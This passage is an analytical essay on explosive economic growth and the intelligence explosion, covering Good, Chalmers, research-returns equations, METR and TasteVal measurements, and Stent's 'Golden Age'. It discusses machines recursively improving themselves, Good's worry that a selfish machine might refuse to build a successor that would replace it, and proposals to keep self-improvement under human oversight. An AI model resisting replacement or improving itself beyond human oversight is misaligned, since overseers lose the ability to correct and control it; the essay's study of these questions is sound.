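Kremer tested the idea on places that had lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. By 1500 the largest region had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer's theory predicts this order. But these are only five cases, and large regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

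The economist David Roodman (2020) applied a similar equation to world output and added random shocks to produce a range of possible futures instead of a single date. Using data from 10,000 BCE onward, he found a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. He did not expect this to happen, but took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady recent growth suggests. He also showed that adding natural resources to the model can turn explosive growth into a collapse. Growth in recent decades had been slower than his equation predicted.

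Robin Hanson (2000) divided the same long history into three eras of exponential growth. The doubling time of output fell by a factor of about 250 from hunting to farming, and by about 140 from farming to industry. Another jump of that size would cut it from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson thought this only weakly suggested that a new era might begin within a century, and his caution seems right, since there are only two earlier jumps to go on.

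### How fewer births might have cancelled a singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander brought these ideas to a wider audience in *1960* (Alexander, 2019), which argued that the world had been heading for a singularity until population growth slowed in the 1960s. Progress had depended on turning extra output into extra people, some of whom became inventors. When families shrank, the economy kept growing but no longer produced inventors at an accelerating rate. Machines made up for part of the loss by letting each worker produce more, but they did not generate ideas. In the essay's introduction, as read in the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander calls it "very speculative" and credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

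The timing is a problem for Alexander's argument. A child born in 1970 would not have started work as a scientist until the 1990s, so falling birth rates cannot explain a slowdown in ideas during the 1970s. The number of researchers also kept growing much faster than the population, as countries educated more people and paid more of them to do research. Fewer births could slow progress in the long run, but they explain the end of hyperbolic population growth much better than they explain what happened to technology.

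Alexander's essay ends with a way the singularity could return. If AI can do research, money can buy researchers without anyone having to raise and educate them. Tom Davidson (2021), then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, worked this out in a long report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by at least 30% a year. In the old loop, ideas raised output, output supported more people, and people had more ideas. In the new one, output funds more AI systems, which produce the ideas. The number of computers can grow far faster than the human population, so the new loop could be much quicker.

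Davidson thought explosive growth this century was plausible but not certain. New ideas might become harder to find at a faster rate than the supply of researchers grows. A few essential tasks that AI cannot do could also limit growth across the whole economy, however cheap everything else became. For example, if a new drug still needs a five-year trial, a million AI chemists will mostly add to the number of drugs waiting for trials.

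### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel (2020), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the historical evidence behind much of this. He argued that estimates of population and output before modern times are too poor to distinguish steadily accelerating growth from long periods of slow growth with a few jumps between them. If growth has always accelerated, forecasters would naturally expect more acceleration and would need to explain the recent slowdown. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, its causes do not tell us when to expect another jump.

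The figures that Kremer used show how serious the problem is. DeLong (1998) summarises them and reports that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950. The last column below divides the yearly growth rate by the mid-period population in billions, so it should stay about the same if that is true.

| Period | Population, start to end (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
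|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.5% |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 0.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 0.3% |

The column varies by a factor of nearly ten. Growth was slower in the first thousand years AD than in the thousand years before, even though there were more people. Plagues and the fall of empires may account for that, or the early figures may be wrong. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, just over half of the 170 million listed here, so even his close fit depended on which old estimates he used.

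The datasets also provide little check on one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces their sources. The economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his estimates before 1500. DeLong built his series of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson then used DeLong's series. Two of these studies may therefore agree only because they rely on the same guess.

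Defenders of the smooth curve can point to the better figures after 1500. Population grew more than twice as fast in 1500–1750 as in 1000–1500, before steam power had changed much, so the Industrial Revolution does not look like a jump from a flat line. Yakovenko's results partly support each side. He needs a new curve from about 1700, which favours a jump, but his earlier curve was already accelerating. His results cannot settle the matter because they too depend on reconstructed populations before 1800.

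A second reply is that a history of jumps does not guarantee steady growth in future. Hanson's eras are jumps, and if his pattern continued, the next would be more dramatic than anything on Roodman's curve before its final years. But the pattern is very little help in predicting the date.

The case for Davidson's loop is less vulnerable to Garfinkel's objection because it does not depend on population estimates for periods such as the Bronze Age. The loop requires AI systems that can replace researchers, and each round of research must produce enough new ideas to make a larger next round possible.

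## Good's 1965 argument that machines would design better machines

The best-known argument for such a loop comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The full version takes up one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which Vinge later built on. It runs roughly like this:

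1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

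Good thought that someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century, probably with the help of a very large artificial neural network. Nobody had done so by 2000. He was right about neural networks, but he also thought that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or thought. Much of his paper is about how brains might store memories and meanings. Engineers later made neural networks powerful without much of that understanding.

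Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before the condition that the machine be docile. Good found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom raised the point. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected by 1998 that "survival" should read "extinction".

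He also saw a problem with the explosion. A selfish machine might not want to design a better one, because the better one would replace it. In 1962 he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that people could dispute it one step at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, unless something prevents it, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. His dates are much looser than Good's. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

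The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers's argument requires a method that people can extend, such as a training process that gives better results with more computing power or better algorithms. Having children produces human-level intelligence but does not qualify, because parents cannot produce a superhuman intelligence by doing it more skilfully. Copying a human brain faithfully might not qualify either, because a faster copy is not necessarily more intelligent.

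Chalmers fills a gap in Good's reasoning at the step from AI+ to AI++. It is not obvious that a machine that designs better than people can design a machine better than itself. But if people designed it, it is one of the machines that people can design, and it can design a better machine than any of those, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

This gives an endless series of improvements, but they might shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one 5% more intelligent, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine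 is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 26th is more than ten times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be meaningfully measured this way.

Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis is weak. He points out that fairly small differences between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. His example compares Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. But he picked Turing because Turing succeeded, and Turing had colleagues and a century of mathematics to work with. Chalmers thought that denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and when he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

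He allowed for several other obstacles. Intelligence may have a ceiling not far above ours, or the path to much greater intelligence may have a gap that small improvements cannot cross. Machines might also get better at designing machines without getting better at other things, such as medicine or politics. Finally, machines that could continue the series might not do so, because a disaster or people stop them or because they lack motivation.

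### When a research loop speeds up

Economists have a simple equation that makes the question of shrinking improvements more precise. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the amount of useful work that AI software does on a given computer, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra research effort achieves. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0.5, a technology that has become four times better improves at half the rate, unless research effort rises to compensate.

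While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. In Good's argument, R depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A doubles. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

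Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. If λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so the infinite series of doublings ends after about 15 years. If λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress never stops but keeps slowing. The table shows how many years each thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) would take.

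| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Second thousandfold | 3.7 | 10 | 27.9 |
| Third thousandfold | 1.9 | 10 | 55.7 |

The columns differ by less than a factor of two at first and by a factor of about 30 by the last row. An r slightly above 1 would not produce an immediate explosion, and an r slightly below 1 would still allow a lot of progress. The first column's infinite end is no more realistic than von Foerster's infinite population, because improvements must become harder to find as software approaches the most that a computer can do. β therefore rises, and r eventually falls below 1. The practical question is how much software improves before then.

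### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that people who expect such an explosion rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom has justified the claim.

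One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. His evidence includes a study of American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This undermines the assumption that constant effort brings constant percentage growth. But the equation already accounts for harder ideas through β, and the chip figures imply a high r. Over about 43 years, transistor numbers doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so r was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the same study implies an r of about 0.3. Whether AI software is more like chips or the whole economy has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the general fact that ideas get harder to find.

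Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI did 90% of the work of research instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would be ten times faster but could get no faster. Experiments that need a lot of computer time are the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. A defender of the explosion can reply that researchers find ways around slow steps, such as predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. That works for some experiments, but nobody knows whether it works for enough of them, and an explosion needs it to keep working through many doublings.

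Thorstad's other main complaint is that the evidence does not match the size of the claim. Many trends grow exponentially for a while and then slow down, so a few years of fast growth are weak evidence about dozens of generations of machines. Huge increases in computing power have also produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because intelligence has no natural unit for judging whether a gain is small. The loop depends on how much research machines can do, which could double simply because twice as many copies fit on the same computers. His point about long trends holds up better. Still, an explosion that stopped after ten doublings would make software a thousand times more efficient, even though it would fall short of what Good predicted.

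### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both figures are uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is about 1.5 halvings a year. If research effort doubled every year, r would be about 1.5, and if it tripled, r would be about 0.95. Even if effort is known to have doubled yearly, their range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time puts r anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4.

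Some fields have better records. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), of the research organisation Epoch AI, compared improvements in the chess program Stockfish with its developers' effort and estimated r at about 0.8. Their estimates for other kinds of software were mostly higher, with wide margins of error.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has used figures like these to estimate what would follow if AI did all AI research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 58%. From their simulations, they estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that more than ten years' progress would fit into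 the same time. Their ranges rest partly on judgement, so the results are less certain than their precision suggests.

Another problem with these estimates is that many new algorithms work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could attribute less than a hundredfold gain to improvements that help at any scale. Most of the rest came from designs, above all the transformer, whose advantage grows as companies train larger models. During a software explosion, computing power would be nearly constant, so companies would miss much of this gain.

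Tom Davidson, whose 2021 work described the wider economic loop, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025. The old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power as the new ones to match that model, but at the 2025 scale the new algorithms would have been only 2.5 times better. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, which would leave computing power little time to grow between comparisons and so keep the distortion small.

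His own numbers are a reason for more caution. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so a fall from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. These figures are invented and don't measure the true correction, but a modest correction matters when the central estimate is so close to the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish what their new algorithms achieve at the previous year's scale, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about the correction.

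Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. A machine with brilliant ideas about network design would therefore have contributed only to the smaller of these two gains. This does not rule out a loop of self-improvement, since AI systems can also clean and select data. The result applies to small training runs, where designs that need scale would show little benefit.

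### How much computing power limits research

If research needs both thinking and experiments, we cannot predict from r alone what happens when thinking becomes nearly free. We also need to know how well thinking can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the staff and computing budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company uses more of one input when the other becomes relatively expensive. If the elasticity is above 1, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, the shortage would eventually hold research back.

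Their main estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so a fixed number of computers can run fewer of them over time. Under that assumption, the estimate fell to about −0.1, effectively zero, which would mean that thinking and computing power are needed in fixed proportions. Data from four companies over ten years cannot show which assumption is right, but the choice determines whether the loop can run without new computers.

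An intelligence explosion limited by computing power could still continue, because AI could also design better chips and help build factories for them. That loop would be slower and would depend on suppliers, construction and power stations.

### Faster progress in 2026

By late 2026 AI was already doing part of the research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely cited measure of progress and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon refers to work that takes a person ten hours, not to how long the model runs.

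*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress on this measure has sped up since METR's original study, which found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024.

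METR's time horizon trend has held up in some independent checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another flaw in the scale. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models progressed through that range easily. This cannot explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past that range.

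The kind of task matters more for Good's argument. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, but the machines of 2026 are much better at some parts of research than at others. People still do the parts that machines do worse, and the time they take limits how fast machines can design better machines.

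### What a doubling of pace can show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data about training, computing power and staff. Summarizing the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

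If METR is right, AI makes AI research faster, but the research equation allows this whether r is above or below 1. In the case where r is 0.8, the loop dies down, but the growth rate still jumps by 32% if AI suddenly doubles the research effort. If effort then stays at its new level, growth returns to its old rate once the software has become 74% better. An observer during the jump would see progress speeding up. Doubling the pace, as METR reports for Anthropic, would take about 5.7 times the research effort in this case and about 3.2 times in the case where r is 1.2. We cannot tell from the doubling alone which case we are in.

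There may also be a simpler explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's rate doubled a year or so later, perhaps because it was slower to begin the same kind of training on a large scale. Each company would then have had a single jump. A self-sustaining loop should produce further acceleration, so one test is whether Anthropic's pace rises again without another new method or a large increase in computing power.

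### OpenAI's loss figures

A different measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is called loss or log-perplexity, and it is lower when a model predicts better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this measure for its models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At a loss of 0.99, a model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and at 0.76 that number falls to 2.1.

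Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Pachocki wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an avalanche as soon as 2027, as AI's results in mathematics already had.

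The bend in the line is large and surprising, since existing scaling laws suggest that loss should get harder to reduce. But it covers only a few months and one company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce the same bend without any help from AI. In that case the line should soon flatten again, whereas a loop would keep it steep or make it steeper.

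Loss also does not reflect much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A company could therefore speed up without its loss curve changing.

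To slow the process down, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, though he also saw drawbacks in a limit based on loss. In Chalmers's terms, such an agreement would be a way to prevent the explosion without disproving the argument for it.

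### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Experiments are useful only if they are well chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the skill of choosing them separately from programming. It used eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 hired human experts, who worked under the same conditions.

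The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result that the AI reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. It is close to the measure needed for the research equation, because choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding computing power, which many people expect to be the bottleneck.

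The models' final results, measured by the quality of the best solution after the full 40 hours, improved more steadily. They had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear change in 2025. Models were therefore getting much faster at matching what an expert could achieve, but were not surpassing experts at the same pace. If the harder discoveries require better results than experts can achieve, the compute multiplier overstates how much the loop would gain.

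Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality. Most were existing methods, either tuned or combined in new ways, and some included a substantial change to one part. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' solutions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent much, so the result leaves open whether AI could do so in a longer project.

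The tasks were also tidier than real research, because every problem came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also chose all the problems themselves. Deciding which problem is worth working on is a large part of research, and an AI that did everything else would still depend on people for it.

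Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting AI progress. The model's estimate of the chance that better choices of experiments alone could sustain ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill grows as fast in a laboratory with a vast number of chips, where one experiment can take weeks, as it did on a single chip, where scores usually came back in under ten minutes.

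## Stent in 1969: abundance that ends the wish for progress

Good's loop continues only if a person or machine pursues the next improvement. Gunther Stent (1969) argued in *The coming of the Golden Age* that people would soon stop wanting to. Stent (1924–2008) was a molecular biologist at Berkeley. Vinge cited his book in 1993 when describing a future in which people never properly absorb their riches.

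The first half of the book is a history of molecular genetics, which Stent had worked on since the late 1940s. He recalled that some physicists had once hoped the gene would reveal new laws of nature. Then James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953, and within about fifteen years the field had become, in Stent's view, respectable and dull. In the second half, Stent predicts something similar for civilisation as a whole.

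### How security weakens the drive for progress

Stent called the kind of person who produces progress "Faustian man", after the scholar of German legend who traded his soul for knowledge and power. Such people want to master the world around them. Stent thought they acquired this drive in childhood, from insecurity. The less secure people are, the more control over events they need to survive, and parents raise their children to seek that control. People with a strong drive then invent things that make life safer. Their children grow up with less to fear, so they have less of the drive and pass on less of it, and progress eventually stops.

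He dated the start of the decline to the nineteenth century, when industrial wealth and liberal democracy made middle-class life in the West safer. Because the drive forms in childhood, the effect comes a generation late, and progress can keep speeding up after the drive has begun to weaken. Stent could therefore predict, in the year of the first Moon landing, that progress would reach its limit within a few decades.

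Engineers call such a process negative feedback. The usual example is a thermostat, which turns the heating off when a room is warm and back on when it cools. In the same way, if progress stopped and life became less safe, children would grow up in hardship again and the drive should return. Feedback alone would therefore make progress level off or go in cycles. Progress would end permanently only if something kept life secure without it, and Stent gave that job to a small minority who would still want to work.

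Stent also argued that the idea of progress is recent because progress, though it had been accelerating for thousands of years, was too slow to notice within a lifetime until about two hundred years ago. If technology improves by 0.1% a year, it gets about 6% better over a 60-year life, which few people would notice. At 2% a year it more than triples. At 10% it improves about 300-fold, and much of what people learn when young is useless by middle age. Stent thought that people become alienated and withdraw when change is too fast to adjust to within one lifetime, a worry that Toffler made famous a year later.

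He applied this to the hippies and to the beats, the bohemian writers and dropouts of the 1950s. They could have withdrawn because life was too comfortable or because it changed too fast. Slower change would help people who could not keep up, but not those who had lost interest.

### Why the arts and sciences would end

Stent expected ambition to weaken, and he also thought that the arts and sciences were running out of things to do. In his view, artists had been loosening the rules of style since ancient times, and by the 1960s there were few left to break. A short Kirkus review of *The Coming of the Golden Age* from November 1969 mentions his examples of music composed by chance, novels that reject the form of the novel, and action painting.

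For the sciences, he gave a different reason in each case:

- Chemistry and biology have a finite subject, and scientists had solved or would soon solve their deep problems. In biology he saw three left: how the cells of an embryo become different from one another, how life began, and how the brain works. He expected biologists to solve the problems of the embryo and the origin of life, but suspected that a brain might be unable to explain its own consciousness.
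- Physics has no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were trying to find out.
- Mathematics cannot run out either. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But evolution did not design the human brain for advanced mathematics, and future problems might be too hard for it.

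Stent added that research would become less useful as people overcame hunger, cold and disease. Its results would also become too abstract to mean much to anyone, and fewer people would want to look for more.

### Polynesia as the future

Stent expected a "Golden Age" without toil or ambition if the world avoided war, and he took Polynesia as his model. At one end of society, a minority would keep the machines running and everyone else comfortable. In the middle would be people like the beats, mostly unemployed, who enjoyed sensual pleasures and were still interested in the real world. At the other end would be people like the hippies, mostly unemployable, who no longer distinguished much between the real and the imaginary. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres might supply happiness directly. Stent meant the name "Golden Age" ironically, because he regretted the future he expected.

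Polynesia does not support the argument very well. Its people sailed thousands of kilometres across open ocean to settle the islands. Hawaii's farmers produced some of the largest food surpluses, yet Hawaii had strict social ranks, large temples and frequent wars between chiefs, so plenty of food evidently did not end the will to power there.

### Delbrück and Dickerson

In April 1970, *Engineering and Science*, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), published two reviews of Stent's book by Dickerson and Delbrück under the title *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1970). Max Delbrück, a founder of molecular biology who had directed Stent's research group at Caltech, found the argument about progress persuasive and called the book bold and important. He pointed out that Stent treated student unrest at Berkeley as typical of unrest everywhere and assumed that wealth would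 spread around the world quickly, but he chose not to press these points. He also doubted that anyone in the group had really believed that genetics would produce new laws of physics.

Richard Dickerson, a physical chemist, was much less convinced. He objected mainly that Stent had ignored the only earlier change of comparable size, the adoption of farming around 9000 BC. Dickerson imagined a scholar of hunting who watches people pen animals and scatter seed, and laments that their children will lose the will to hunt. Some early farmers probably did spend their spare time idly. But farming also produced more food than the farmers needed, so other people could become full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed. The scholar could not have foreseen any of this, and Dickerson thought Stent was equally unable to imagine what people would do with their new freedom.

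This is a good argument against Stent's confidence but a weaker one against his claim that abundance ends the wish for progress. By Dickerson's own account, most Europeans still lived as peasants in 1700, and peasants were rarely safe from famine or disease. Farming made it possible to feed specialists without making most people secure, so we can't learn from it what happens when most people are secure. The first cities also came thousands of years after the first farms. Dickerson conceded something to Stent when he noted that farmers domesticated most of their important animals and plants early and then made only slow improvements. He took this as a sign that each great change has its own kind of progress, which slows once the change is over.

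Dickerson also complained that Stent was inconsistent in claiming that chemistry was at a dead end because it was finite and physics because it was infinite. The two claims are compatible, since a science can stop advancing either because nothing is left to discover or because what remains is too hard to reach. A stronger objection is that Stent had a reason ready for every science, so almost any slowdown would have seemed to confirm his view.

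### Biology and physics after 1969

Molecular biology soon became interesting again. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, by 2003 they had read most of the human genome, and in 2012 they learned to edit genes cheaply with the CRISPR system. Stent could have replied that none of this overturned the double helix, and that he had only predicted an end to deep discoveries. He was also right that biologists would come to understand how embryos develop, and in 1980 they began to identify the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body. But he was wrong to expect research to become less useful. During the Covid pandemic, companies used molecular biology to produce vaccines in under a year.

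Physics fits his forecast better. The Large Hadron Collider cost several billion dollars, and its most famous discovery, the Higgs boson, confirmed a prediction from 1964.

The science journalist John Horgan took up Stent's case in *The End of Science* (1996), but put much more weight on the limits of knowledge than on lost ambition. Scientists can discover evolution or the structure of DNA only once, he argued, and if such theories are true, later scientists will mostly fill in details. Those who want more will turn to speculation that nobody can test, which he called "ironic science". In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces of nature, and he won. But two years after his book came out, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which hardly anyone had expected, and Horgan's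 argument gives no way to tell how many such surprises are left.

### More researchers, harder ideas

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose figures on computer chips Thorstad used, measured the problem across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, after adjusting for researchers' pay. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by almost half, so each unit of effort achieved about one forty-first as much growth as before. At this rate the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and new drugs.

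These results support Stent's claim about the sciences better than his claim that abundance would end the wish for progress. If ideas are harder to find, he was partly right that the sciences would be harder to advance, though this falls well short of showing that they are finished. But a society that had lost the wish for progress would not have increased its research effort 23-fold. Americans became more than twice as rich after 1969, yet the share of national income they spent on research rose.

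A defender of Stent could point out that around two in five American scientists and engineers with doctorates were born abroad, many of them in poorer and less secure countries. If security weakens ambition, rich countries may have been importing the ambitious people they no longer produced. Some evidence also suggests that people take part of their new wealth as free time. German workers now work about a third fewer hours a year than West Germans did in 1970. However, a society that works shorter hours is still very different from one of beats and hippies, and immigrants may come mainly because the laboratories and salaries are better.

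The number of human researchers cannot keep doubling every 13 years. Stent's exception to the end of progress, a greater-than-human intelligence, therefore matters more now than it did in 1969.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The exception matters most for mathematics, where Stent thought that the subject was endless and only the brain was limited. A recent test case is the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that it concerns the prime numbers, which become sparser in an irregular way as numbers grow. Riemann connected their pattern to the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

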